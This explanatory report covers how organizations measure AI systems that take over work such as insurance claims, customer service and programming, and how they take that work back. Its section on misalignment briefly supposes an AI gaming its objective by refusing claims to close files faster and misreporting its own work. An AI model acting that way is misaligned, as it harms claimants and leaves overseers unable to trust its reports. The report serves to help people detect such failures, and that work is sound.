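# How organizations notice and reverse delegation of work to underperforming AI

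## Handing work to AI and taking it back

An organization delegates work to artificial intelligence (AI) when it gives an AI system tasks that its own people did or would otherwise have done. Companies and public bodies now delegate programming, customer service, insurance claims handling and prescription renewals. Some of the systems do this work worse than people did. When that happens, the organization has to notice the problem and then decide whether to give the work back to people, though some of those who used to do it may have left.

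*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as a series of decisions that allocate a task and also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability for it. A system that can refuse a customer's claim, for example, holds a power that somebody in the firm used to hold, whereas a spelling checker takes over a chore without changing anyone's authority. The framework also lists properties of a task that affect how safely anyone can delegate it, including verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) and reversibility (how far someone can undo its effects). Decisions on insurance claims are hard to verify, because finding out whether a refusal was right usually means reading the whole file again, which is most of the work of handling the claim.

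A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 claims a month. It used to employ 20 claims handlers, who cost $100,000 a month, or $10 a claim. An AI system now does the work for $40,000 a month, or $4 a claim. The first month's accounts show the $60,000 saving, but not whether claimants get the right answer as often as before.

### Three degrees of delegation

At the lowest degree of delegation, the AI drafts and a person decides. Programming at Google works this way. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI generates about three-quarters of the company's new code and engineers approve it. At the insurer, the AI would propose a payment and a handler would approve it.

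At the next degree, the AI decides and a person reviews its work afterwards or watches and steps in. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch that off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to active monitoring. That is plausible, but an interruption only shows that someone was watching at that moment, and it is unclear how closely users monitored the other 91% of turns.

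At the highest degree, the AI acts alone. Lemonade is the closest real counterpart to the invented insurer. According to its 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*), Lemonade had automated roughly 55% of its claims from start to finish by the end of that year, and its claims bot passed the rest to human experts. The percentage is a share of claims, not dollars, and the automated claims are presumably smaller and simpler than the rest.

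A single program can pass through all three degrees. Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines through Doctronic, an AI service, for $4. Under the design described in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 cases before prescriptions go to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) adds that these counts apply separately to each group of medicines, and that the system then works alone, calling a clinician only when its own rules require it. The Utah Department of Commerce required consistent safety in the first phase before the second could start (*Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). In April 2026 a physician still had to approve every renewal. From January through September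 the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to company data reported by the Utah broadcaster KUER and cited by Nonalgorithmic.

Three degrees are a simplification. Researchers who study how people work with machines have used finer scales for decades, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, which is more useful to an organization with a disappointing system. Developers can make even a very capable agent ask before every step, so an organization may be able to lower the degree of delegation without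 waiting for a better model.

The degree of delegation on paper can also differ from the degree in practice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. Suppose a handler at the insurer sees only the AI's summary of a claim and its proposed payment, and has a minute to approve them. The handler holds the formal authority, but the AI holds most of the real authority. The insurer would describe this as the lowest degree of delegation, even though the claimant's payment would depend mostly on the AI. The same problem limits Anthropic's estimate that 73% of the actions its models take through customers' software have a human in the loop in some way. The estimate, which Anthropic's model produced by classifying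 about a million actions, does not show how much those humans could see or how often they changed anything. More reassuringly, only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

### What counts as underperformance

An AI system underperforms when it does the delegated work worse than the best available alternative would, taking quality, cost and harm into account. The standard is not perfection, because the people who handled the work before also made mistakes. Waymo's driverless cars call a remote specialist when they meet an ambiguous road, but Singh and colleagues note that the cars crash less often than human benchmarks. A long list of Waymo's failures would therefore not by itself show underperformance.

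An AI service can have a clean safety record and still underperform. In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Department of Commerce judged that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm. But the department did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Without those measures, nobody can tell whether the service is better than calling the doctor's office.

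Singh and colleagues separate capability from reliability, which a single score tends to blur together. Capability is how good the system's output is when the system works, and reliability is how often it works. If the insurer's AI were excellent but could not process one claim in 20, people would have to settle 500 claims a month, as many as each of the 20 handlers used to. Those people are part of the insurer's fallback, meaning the people, skills and procedures that can do the work when the AI cannot. An insurer that compares only the quality of finished claims will not notice that it needs a fallback.

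Average error rates can also mislead, because a system can make fewer mistakes than people overall but more of the mistakes that do the most damage. Suppose 9,800 of the insurer's monthly claims are routine and 200 are unusual, such as a house fire with a disputed cause. A mistake on a routine claim costs $100 to fix. The table gives invented results for the old handlers, the AI alone, and a mixed arrangement in which two handlers, costing $5,000 a month each, take the unusual claims.

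| | 20 handlers | AI alone | AI plus two handlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on routine claims | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Mistakes on unusual claims | 10 | 45 | 10 |
| Share of all claims wrong | 3.1% | 2.45% | 2.1% |
| Running cost per month | $100,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Total cost if an unusual mistake costs $1,000 | $140,000 | $105,000 | $80,000 |
| Total cost if an unusual mistake costs $5,000 | $180,000 | $285,000 | $120,000 |

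The AI has a lower error rate and lower running costs than the 20 handlers, but whether it is the better choice also depends on the cost of a mistake on an unusual claim. It saves $60,000 in running costs and $10,000 in routine mistakes, but makes 35 more mistakes on unusual claims. If each of those mistakes costs more than $2,000, the AI underperforms the people it replaced.

The AI alone underperforms the mixed arrangement at both prices. The best alternative is often a combination of people and AI, and an organization that compares its system only with the old way of working may keep a system it could easily improve. But the mixed arrangement depends on a person or system picking out the 200 unusual claims in advance. Lemonade's bot tries to do this by sending human experts the claims it lacks authority to settle and those in which it detects problems.

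When an insurer assesses the AI's mistakes, it has to count the harm to claimants as well as its own losses. If the AI wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant gives up, the insurer keeps the money, so one of the worst mistakes would appear in its accounts as a saving.

### Underperformance and misalignment

Most underperformance probably has ordinary causes, such as missing data or claims unlike any in the system's training data. A more unusual cause is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, uses a wider definition that also covers goals that conflict with society's intentions.

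Tomašev and colleagues describe two ways this can happen without any hidden agenda. Designers may give a system an imperfect or incomplete objective, or the system may exploit a loophole in the objective and score well while defeating its purpose. If training rewarded the insurer's AI for closing files quickly, it might have learned that refusing a claim closes a file faster than investigating it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, places exploiting loopholes among the more concerning cases, short of the extreme in which a model would hold a durable objective incompatible with human control. According to CSIS, studies have not demonstrated such objectives in deployed frontier models, though models have taken harmful actions associated with that risk.

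An incompetent system tends to do badly on whatever measure the insurer checks. But a system that has learned to close files quickly will do very well on speed, so an insurer that checks speed will mistake the failure for success.

### Repairing, scaling back, taking back and shutting down

An insurer that finds its AI underperforming can repair the system, scale it back, or take work back from it. Repairing the system means changing its instructions, retraining it or replacing it with a different model. None of these counts as taking work back, because AI still does the work. Scaling the system back means giving it a smaller role, such as drafting decisions it used to make or handling only routine claims. Taking work back means returning some or all of the delegated work to people. The last two overlap. For example, an insurer that moves 200 unusual claims from the AI to two human handlers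 does both.

When an organization shuts a system down, the work may go to people, to another system or to nobody. After Arkansas began using an algorithm to set hours of home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance program, many people with disabilities lost hours. One of them asked the state in writing to turn the algorithm off and go back to assessment by people. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) recount in *The Fall of an Algorithm* that officials resisted, and that the state abandoned the algorithm three years later, after a state court had invalidated it. A government can turn off an algorithm without going back to assessment by people, which requires assessors who still know how to assess.

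Johnson and colleagues studied 40 systems that critics wanted gone and found that organizations had abandoned 24 of them. This is not a count of cases where people took work back from AI, because the researchers included systems that organizations dropped before ever using them and did not require that people take over the work. They also chose cases that were well documented publicly, so the 24 out of 40 does not show how often organizations in general give up failing systems.

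### Rehiring people and using less AI

News that a firm is hiring again is weak evidence that it has taken work back from AI. The Washington Times (2026) reported that, after customers complained, some e-commerce and financial technology companies had quietly rehired writers, engineers and customer service workers whom they had replaced with bots. Those companies may well have taken work back. But the same article reported that IBM, Salesforce, Google and Meta had added people in redefined roles to help steer their AI services, which increases staff without reducing the use of AI. A firm can also take work back without hiring anyone, as the insurer would if it gave its 200 unusual claims to staff it already employed.

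The original job cuts are hard to interpret too, because firms sometimes blame AI for cuts they made for other reasons, a practice critics call AI washing. The Reuters report *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring* (Jose and Chen, 2026) describes how the airline Qantas announced in November 2026 that it would cut 850 jobs and move some corporate functions offshore in an AI-driven overhaul. Uri Gal, a business professor at the University of Sydney, asked why the work first had to go to another group of employees if AI was making the jobs redundant. Gal also said companies have an incentive to present cuts this way, because cutting costs may draw criticism, while calling the same cuts an AI transformation can make a company look innovative. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm quoted by Fortune (2026), suspects that some employers would rather blame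 AI than admit that they hired too many people.

These suspicions about motive do not show that AI did none of the work, but they make the totals doubtful. US employers cited AI in 112,713 announced job cuts from January through July 2026, about 24% of all the cuts they announced, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The count, from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, records the reasons employers gave. If the real reason was cost, AI may never have been given the work, in which case a firm that later rehires is not taking work back from AI. The Washington Times noted that there is no reliable national count of US workers who lost their jobs to chatbots and later regained them, partly because firms fold AI-related layoffs into wider restructuring. Estimates therefore have to come from surveys of employers.

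### The order of the tasks

Before the AI starts, the insurer has to measure how well the 20 handlers settle claims, because it can't do so once they stop. After the handover, it has to check the AI's decisions against that record. Checks miss things, so it also needs a way for complaints from staff, claimants and outsiders to reach a person who can act on them. Then it has to work out what going back would cost, which tends to rise as former handlers find other jobs and those who stay get out of practice. With that figure, it can decide whether to repair the system, wait for a better one or take the work back. Taking the work back comes last, but the insurer should do much of the preparation before the handover, while the people who know the work are still there. If the system turns out to be misaligned, the insurer has the same tasks but less reason to trust the system's reports about its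 own work.

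## Measuring the work before AI takes it over

Suppose the insurer checks a month of the AI's decisions and finds 245 mistakes in 10,000 claims. That is an improvement if its handlers used to make 310 mistakes in the same number of claims, but a decline if they used to make 150. An insurer that recorded only how many claims its handlers closed, and at what cost, can't tell which happened. It lacks a baseline, a measurement of how well people did the work before the AI took it over.

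Haste is probably one reason firms don't measure work before handing it to AI. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% of whom said the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. In the same survey, only one in four AI projects had delivered the return it promised. The rest may not have underperformed, because a promised return is a forecast. A project can miss an optimistic forecast and still do the work better than people did, or meet its forecast by cutting costs while quality falls.

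To get a baseline, the insurer could draw a random sample of recent files and have experienced handlers decide each claim again without seeing the original decision. It would record the error rate for routine and unusual claims separately, along with each claim's cost, how long the claimant waited and whether they later complained. The insurer could do some of this after the handover, using the old files. But a file leaves out much of what a handler learned on the phone, and the people who could explain an odd decision may have left by then.

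### Ways to compare the AI with people

A historical baseline compares the AI's work with the handlers' earlier work. It costs little to collect and disturbs nobody, but other things change at the same time. If a mild winter makes claims simpler, or better training was already reducing mistakes, the AI will appear to have caused the improvement.

Running both side by side avoids this, because the AI and the handlers decide the same claims in the same month. The handlers must not see the AI's answers, and only the handlers' decisions take effect. For 1,000 claims this would cost the insurer an extra $4,000, and an experienced person would have to settle the disagreements. Somebody should also reread a few claims that both agreed on, since both may have made the same mistake. The main limitation is that claimants never receive the AI's decisions, so the insurer can't learn how they would respond,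 such as whether they would appeal.

In a staged rollout, the insurer hands over one region at a time and compares the regions using AI with those still waiting. A rise in repair prices would affect both groups. Managers may want to start with the region where they expect the fewest problems, which would make the AI look better than it is, so the insurer should draw lots for the order. The comparison ends when the last region switches, so it won't cover any changes the supplier later makes to the model.

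A holdout is a share of cases, chosen at random, that people go on handling without AI. With 10,000 claims a month, a 5% holdout would leave people 500, which is one handler's workload. Each of those claims costs $6 more than it would with the AI, so the holdout costs $3,000 of the $60,000 the AI could save each month. Because the choice is random, the claims people handle are similar on average to those the AI handles, even in ways nobody recorded. The two groups can be compared for as long as the AI does the work.

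If one handler takes all 500 held-out claims, the insurer is comparing the AI with only that handler, so it would do better to spread the claims among several people. Only about ten of the 500 would be unusual, too few to show much, which is a reason to hold out a larger share of unusual claims. Some claimants may object that chance decides whether a person handles their claim. That objection is strong once the insurer knows which does worse, the AI or the handlers, but it doesn't know this at the start.

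This insurer would probably get the best value from measuring a sample of old files before the handover and keeping a small holdout afterwards. Where one wrong decision could do serious harm, it makes more sense to run the AI alongside the existing process without using its decisions, so that its mistakes affect nobody.

### Calls avoided and cost per case

All of these comparisons depend on what the insurer measures. A proxy metric is an easily collected number that stands in for the result an organization wants. A common one in customer service is calls avoided, the number of calls that no longer reach staff. This figure was in dispute when Commonwealth Bank in Australia introduced a voice bot.

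Suppose the insurer's staff used to take 4,000 calls a month and solved the caller's problem in 90% of them, or 3,600. A bot now answers first, and only 1,000 calls reach the staff, so the insurer counts 3,000 calls avoided. The bot solved the problem in 1,800 of those, but another 700 callers gave up and 500 wrote letters instead. The count includes all three groups, so a bot could raise it without solving any problems. If the staff still solve the problem in 90% of the calls they take, the number of problems solved on the phone has fallen 25%, from 3,600 to 2,700, while calls to staff have fallen 75%.

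The insurer could estimate how many problems were solved by asking a random sample of callers a week later whether theirs was. It could also check whether customers made contact again about the same matter, by phone, letter or any other route.

Cost per case is misleading in a similar way, because it leaves out later costs. The insurer's AI is cheaper to run than the handlers were, but it costs more overall if its mistakes on unusual claims are expensive enough. A claimant whom the AI refuses in January may not complain until April, and the cost then comes out of the complaints department's budget. This makes the AI look successful for the first few months. The insurer can correct for this by linking each complaint to the original claim, recording whether the AI or a person decided that claim, and comparing only claims of the same age.

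### Klarna's figures

Klarna, a Swedish company that offers "buy now, pay later" loans, is probably the best-known firm to announce that it had delegated a lot of work to AI and then seem to regret it. In February 2024 it said that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna reported that customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that satisfaction was on par with that for human agents. It said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, and Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million gain.

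The fall in repeat inquiries is the most useful of these numbers because it comes closest to measuring how many problems were solved, although repeat inquiries also fall when customers give up. The resolution times are harder to interpret, because an assistant that gets the simplest questions will finish faster whatever its quality. The assistant's share of chats may overstate what it achieved. Ivanova reports that Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant, told followers that it recited Klarna's documentation and quickly passed him to human support. He also praised it for not making things up.

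The figure of 700 agents depends on assumptions that are hard to reconstruct. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, or 600 hours a month for each of 700 agents, which is nearly four times a full-time job. Human agents may have handled several chats at once, or the 11 minutes may have included waiting. Most of the agents were also not Klarna's own staff, since the company outsources customer service work, as Fortune (2024) reported in August.

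A historical baseline can mislead if costs were already falling before the AI was introduced, as they were at Klarna. According to the newsletter Fintech Takes, which reviewed the filing for Klarna's stock market listing, customer service and operations cost the company $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. Costs fell by $47 million in 2023, before the assistant launched in February 2024, and by another $37 million in 2024. Crediting the assistant with the full $84 million drop since 2022 would therefore include $47 million that it could not have caused.

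According to The Information, the same filing credited the assistant with $39 million of savings in 2024, slightly more than the entire fall in costs that year. Both numbers could be right if costs would otherwise have risen as Klarna grew, but nobody observed what service would have cost without the assistant. A holdout would have given Klarna an estimate. The company's later measure has the same weakness. The trade publication CX Dive reported that service costs fell from $0.32 to $0.19 per transaction between the first quarter of 2023, about a year before the assistant existed, and the first quarter of 2025.

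### Was Klarna's change of course a reversal?

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He said that customers must always be able to reach a person and that the company was recruiting. In its earnings report that month, Klarna described customer satisfaction as steady since the rollout.

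These statements may not conflict. Average satisfaction can hold steady while the minority of customers with difficult problems get worse service. It is also unclear how much of the criticism concerned the assistant. Siemiatkowski then talked about investing in the quality of human support, which Klarna had been buying from contractors. By September he was more direct, saying that Klarna may have gone too far in using AI to cut costs at the expense of service and product improvement, according to Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025).

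Klarna's actual change was much smaller than its chief executive's statements suggested. Ivanova reported that the new scheme had two freelance agents at the time, and that a spokesperson called the company "very much still AI-first" and said it was still not replacing most employees who left. Another spokesperson told CX Dive that the assistant was still handling two-thirds of customer inquiries, the same share Klarna had reported for chats 15 months earlier. One aim of the scheme was to replace thousands of outsourced workers with other people, which would leave the AI's share unchanged.

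Klarna has since expanded its use of AI. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, CX Dive reported. In its results for the end of 2025, Klarna credited AI-enabled productivity for a change in its cost structure. Since the end of 2022, its headcount had fallen by 49% and its operating expenses by 8%, while revenue had grown by 104%. That comparison also starts before the assistant was introduced, and headcounts reported by Banking Dive show that the workforce had already shrunk by 21% in 2023. In Klarna's results for the second quarter of 2026, Siemiatkowski said the company measures progress in transaction margin dollars, roughly revenue minus costs such as credit losses (Klarna, 2026). This is a sensible measure for a lender, but it can rise while customer service gets worse. In November 2026 the company opened a waiting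 list for a personal shopping assistant (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026).

Klarna therefore does not seem to have taken much work back from AI. It promised customers access to people and tried to improve its human service, and it may have dropped plans to automate the rest. The chief executive's admission is still evidence of a quality problem, but the figures Klarna published can't show how serious it was or whether the AI or the contractors were responsible.

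### METR's trial with software developers

Klarna's case leaves open what a careful comparison would have found, but such a comparison exists for programming. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial in early 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

The trial had 16 developers, who had an average of five years' experience on the large open-source projects they worked on. They listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and recorded their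 time.

The effect is the average time with AI allowed divided by the average time without it, minus one. After adjustment for task difficulty, AI made the work take 19% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had forecast a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had forecast 38%.

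The developers' own time records showed the slowdown, yet they didn't notice it. They were good at judging which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. An experienced claims handler may have the same difficulty, so a survey asking the insurer's staff whether AI helps would be a poor substitute for a baseline.

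The trial also shows why the choice of metric matters. Other studies had counted lines of code or completed code submissions, which AI can increase without getting more done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing. To avoid this, Becker and colleagues fixed the list of tasks before the coin flip. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour of work they had forecast, so a firm that counted lines would have concluded that AI was helping.

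The 19% slowdown may not apply to programmers in general. The study had only 16 participants, and the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with their projects, and the projects' size and complexity, contributed to the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and newer models may well be more reliable.

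### What METR found with newer tools

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers (with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these estimates suggest.

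The main reason is that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI, and METR considers its data only very weak evidence of how large the gain is.

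An insurer that waits a year before setting up a holdout could face the same problem, because handlers who have grown used to AI may avoid the claims they have to do alone, or do them carelessly. The comparison would then be a poor measure of how well people can do the work, which is a strong reason to measure their work before AI takes it over.

Speed can also be the wrong thing to measure. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked in three different ways how much AI increased the value of their work, respondents gave median estimates of only 1.4 to 2 times. This may be because people use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, even though the project doesn't need one.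 METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

### The speedup illusion

People who aren't programmers also misjudge AI's effect on speed. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,237 American adults on 24 simple tasks, such as naming an Olympic medalist or finding spelling errors. Of these, 401 predicted how long the tasks would take. The other 836 did the tasks, either alone or with a chatbot running GPT-4o.

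People predicted their unaided times accurately, but tasks took almost a minute longer with AI than they had predicted. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks but no significant time overall. Yu and colleagues call this mismatch between expected and actual time the speedup illusion. They suggest it may arise because AI makes work feel easier, since participants with AI reported less effort even when they took just as long. Frequent users of AI predicted their times no more accurately than others.

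In a larger set of experiments with 2,691 people, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found that participants expected AI to save 55.7 seconds a task when it saved 7.5. Participants who had just done two tasks with AI were more inclined to believe that it saved time than those who had worked alone, and they chose it for 44.5% of the tasks that followed, compared with 27.7%. If the same thing happens at work, staff opinion could become a worse guide to how much time AI saves as staff use it more.

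The tasks took minutes at most, and typing a request to the chatbot used up much of that time. An AI that processes a whole claim without anyone typing a prompt would avoid that delay. The people who made the predictions were also not the people who did the tasks, so the studies show the average error but not how wrong any individual was. They are better evidence that people misjudge AI's speed than that AI fails to save time in ordinary jobs.

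### Benefits that poor metrics hide

A defender of the insurer's AI could fairly reply that bad measurement can also make AI look worse than it is. METR's second trial probably understated the benefit of AI, and a firm that relied on a similar comparison could take work back from a system that was doing it well.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that measured gains depend partly on whether an organization counts the kinds of output that AI can improve. They also cite an experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which AI raised the productivity of customer support agents by 15% on average, but by about 36% among novices and hardly at all among the most experienced. A firm that tested AI only on its most experienced staff would see almost no gain. A firm could also overestimate the benefits. In another experiment they cite, consultants who used AI on a task beyond its abilities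 were 19 percentage points less likely to be accurate. An insurer should therefore record results separately for different kinds of claims and levels of experience.

Some benefits have no baseline because nobody provided the service before. Klarna's assistant works around the clock in more than 35 languages, but a comparison of resolution times does not show the benefit to a customer who would otherwise have waited until morning for an answer. Time records also would not show the lower effort that Yu and colleagues measured, although it may matter a great deal to people who do the work all day.

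At the insurer, the largest hidden benefit might be faster payment. If handlers took two weeks to settle a claim and the AI takes an hour, a family with a flooded kitchen gets its money much sooner, but neither the error rate nor the cost per claim reflects this. The insurer can measure the difference with a holdout as easily as it measures mistakes, if it decides before the handover to record waiting times for both groups.

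## Checking the AI's work after the handover

A baseline shows how often the handlers made mistakes. To find out how often the AI makes them, someone has to judge which of its decisions were wrong. The insurer can have people reread a sample of claims, wait for outcomes to expose mistakes, have a person review every decision, or use another AI as a grader. All of these miss some mistakes, which makes the AI look better than it is.

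### How many claims to check

Suppose the handlers made mistakes on 2% of claims and the AI makes them on 3%. That is 100 extra wrong decisions a month, but the insurer could easily miss the difference in a small sample. In 300 claims, it would expect six mistakes from the handlers and nine from the AI, and luck alone often produces a gap of three.

To work out how many claims it needs, the insurer first has to decide how much risk of error it will accept. The usual choices are a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of seeing a difference when none exists, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If the insurer checks n claims from each group, the gap between the two observed error rates varies by chance, with a standard error of:

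√[(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / n] = √(0.0487 / n)

An observed gap counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of samples to clear that bar, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in all. The true gap is 0.01, so:

n = 2.8² × 0.0487 / 0.01² ≈ 3,800

Checking 3,800 claims from each group at ten minutes a claim takes about 1,270 hours, or eight months of one person's time. At a handler's pay, that costs about $40,000, the same as running the AI for a month. The table applies the formula to other gaps.

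| Handlers' error rate | AI's error rate | Claims to check per group | Hours for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 370 | 125 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 | 1,270 |
| 2% | 2.5% | 13,800 | 4,600 |

An organization can therefore spot a disastrous system within weeks, but it could use one that is slightly worse than people for years without being able to prove it. With a holdout of 500 claims a month, the insurer would need nearly eight months to collect 3,800 that people had handled. If a thorough baseline from old files had established the 2% rate almost exactly, the insurer would need to check only about 1,750 of the AI's claims, but it would have to assume that nothing else had changed.

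Which claims the insurer checks can matter more than how many. In the earlier example, the AI made mistakes on 22.5% of unusual claims and the handlers on 5%. Checking about 60 unusual claims from each group would probably reveal a gap that large, and would take 20 hours in total. The insurer should still check some claims drawn at random from all of them, since it can only single out the categories it has thought of.

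A sample with no mistakes is weaker evidence than it looks. If the AI's true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no mistakes in 300 claims would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Finding none in 300 claims therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 1%, and a 1% rate would mean 100 wrong decisions a month at this insurer. When a sample contains no mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of claims checked, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 claims. The insurer receives only 200 unusual claims a month. If it checked them all and found no mistakes, the AI's underlying error rate on such claims could still be 1.5%.

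### Mistakes that nobody sees

Rereading a claim works only if the file shows what the right decision was, and sometimes that becomes clear only months later or never. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects the difficulties that practitioners report. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Workshop participants lacked reliable right answers to compare an AI's output with. According to one of the papers, such answers are often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable.

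An insurer can wait if it will only learn later whether a decision was right. Checking is harder when the decision itself determines whether the insurer ever learns this. An insurer that investigates a claim for fraud learns whether the suspicion was right, but if it pays without investigating, it usually learns nothing. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a supervisor in this position, using the example of a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy.

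The supervisor does not know whether the machine is better or worse than they are, and starts with some degree of confidence that it is better. Each case then goes as follows:

1. The supervisor forms a judgement about whether to act, and the machine makes a recommendation.
2. The supervisor combines the two, giving the machine more weight the more they trust it, and estimates the probability that the case needs action.
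3. If that probability reaches a fixed threshold, the supervisor acts.
4. After acting, the supervisor learns whether the machine was right and updates their confidence in it by Bayes' rule. After leaving a case alone, they learn nothing and their confidence stays the same.

De Véricourt and Gurkan call the last step verification bias. To see its effect, suppose a better AI flags 90% of the cases that need action and wrongly flags 10% of the others. For a worse AI, the figures are 70% and 30% respectively, and the supervisor's own judgement lies in between, at 80% and 20%. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens in 1,000 cases when action is rarely needed, as with fraud, and when it is usually needed, as when an insurer decides which homes need a surveyor after a hurricane.

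| Per 1,000 cases | Better AI, 10% need action | Worse AI, 10% need action | Better AI, 80% need action | Worse AI, 80% need action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 90 | 70 | 720 | 560 |
| Wrong flags | 90 | 270 | 20 | 60 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 30 | 80 | 240 |
| Correctly left alone | 810 | 630 | 180 | 140 |

A supervisor who follows the AI sees only the first two rows. A correct flag is more likely to come from the better AI (90% against 70%), so it multiplies the odds that the AI is the better one by about 1.3. A wrong flag is three times as likely to come from the worse AI, so it divides those odds by three.

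The better AI working on fraud produces as many wrong flags as correct ones because fraud is rare, and the wrong ones count for more. The supervisor loses confidence, goes back to their own judgement and investigates 260 claims in every thousand. The AI was right about 234 of those, so the supervisor regains confidence, starts following the AI again, and the cycle repeats. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if cases needing action are rare enough, which with these accuracies means less than about 33% of the total.

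The opposite failure can occur when most cases need action. A supervisor who follows the worse AI after the hurricane sends surveyors to 620 homes and finds that 560 needed one. That looks excellent, but nobody counts the other 240 homes that needed one. The supervisor's confidence in the AI tends to rise, and they may end up certain that it is the better one. They may also reach the right conclusion if they start out sceptical or early cases happen to go badly. With these accuracies, the mistake becomes possible when more than about 65% of cases need action.

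A supervisor who distrusts machines, and so gives extra weight to their errors, is less likely to mistakenly think a worse AI is better, but with enough distrust can become convinced that a better one is worse.

The result depends on the supervisor ignoring the cases they leave alone. De Véricourt and Gurkan also prove that a supervisor who reasons correctly from those cases eventually learns the truth. In the fraud example, the better AI flags 180 claims in every thousand and the worse one 340, so the number of flags is evidence of which AI is in use. Busy people may plausibly overlook this evidence, but the model assumes that they do and can't show how often it happens.

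A supervisor who sees the outcome of every case also learns how well the AI performs. In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, Gurkan recommends learning from the machine constantly instead of selectively. For the insurer, the most practical way is probably to investigate a small random sample of the claims the AI did not flag. These investigations cost money and will irritate some honest claimants, but they provide the only direct evidence of what the AI misses.

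### People as checkers

Many organizations would rather have a person approve each decision than audit a sample afterwards. Approval works only if the person would notice a wrong decision. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads to errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

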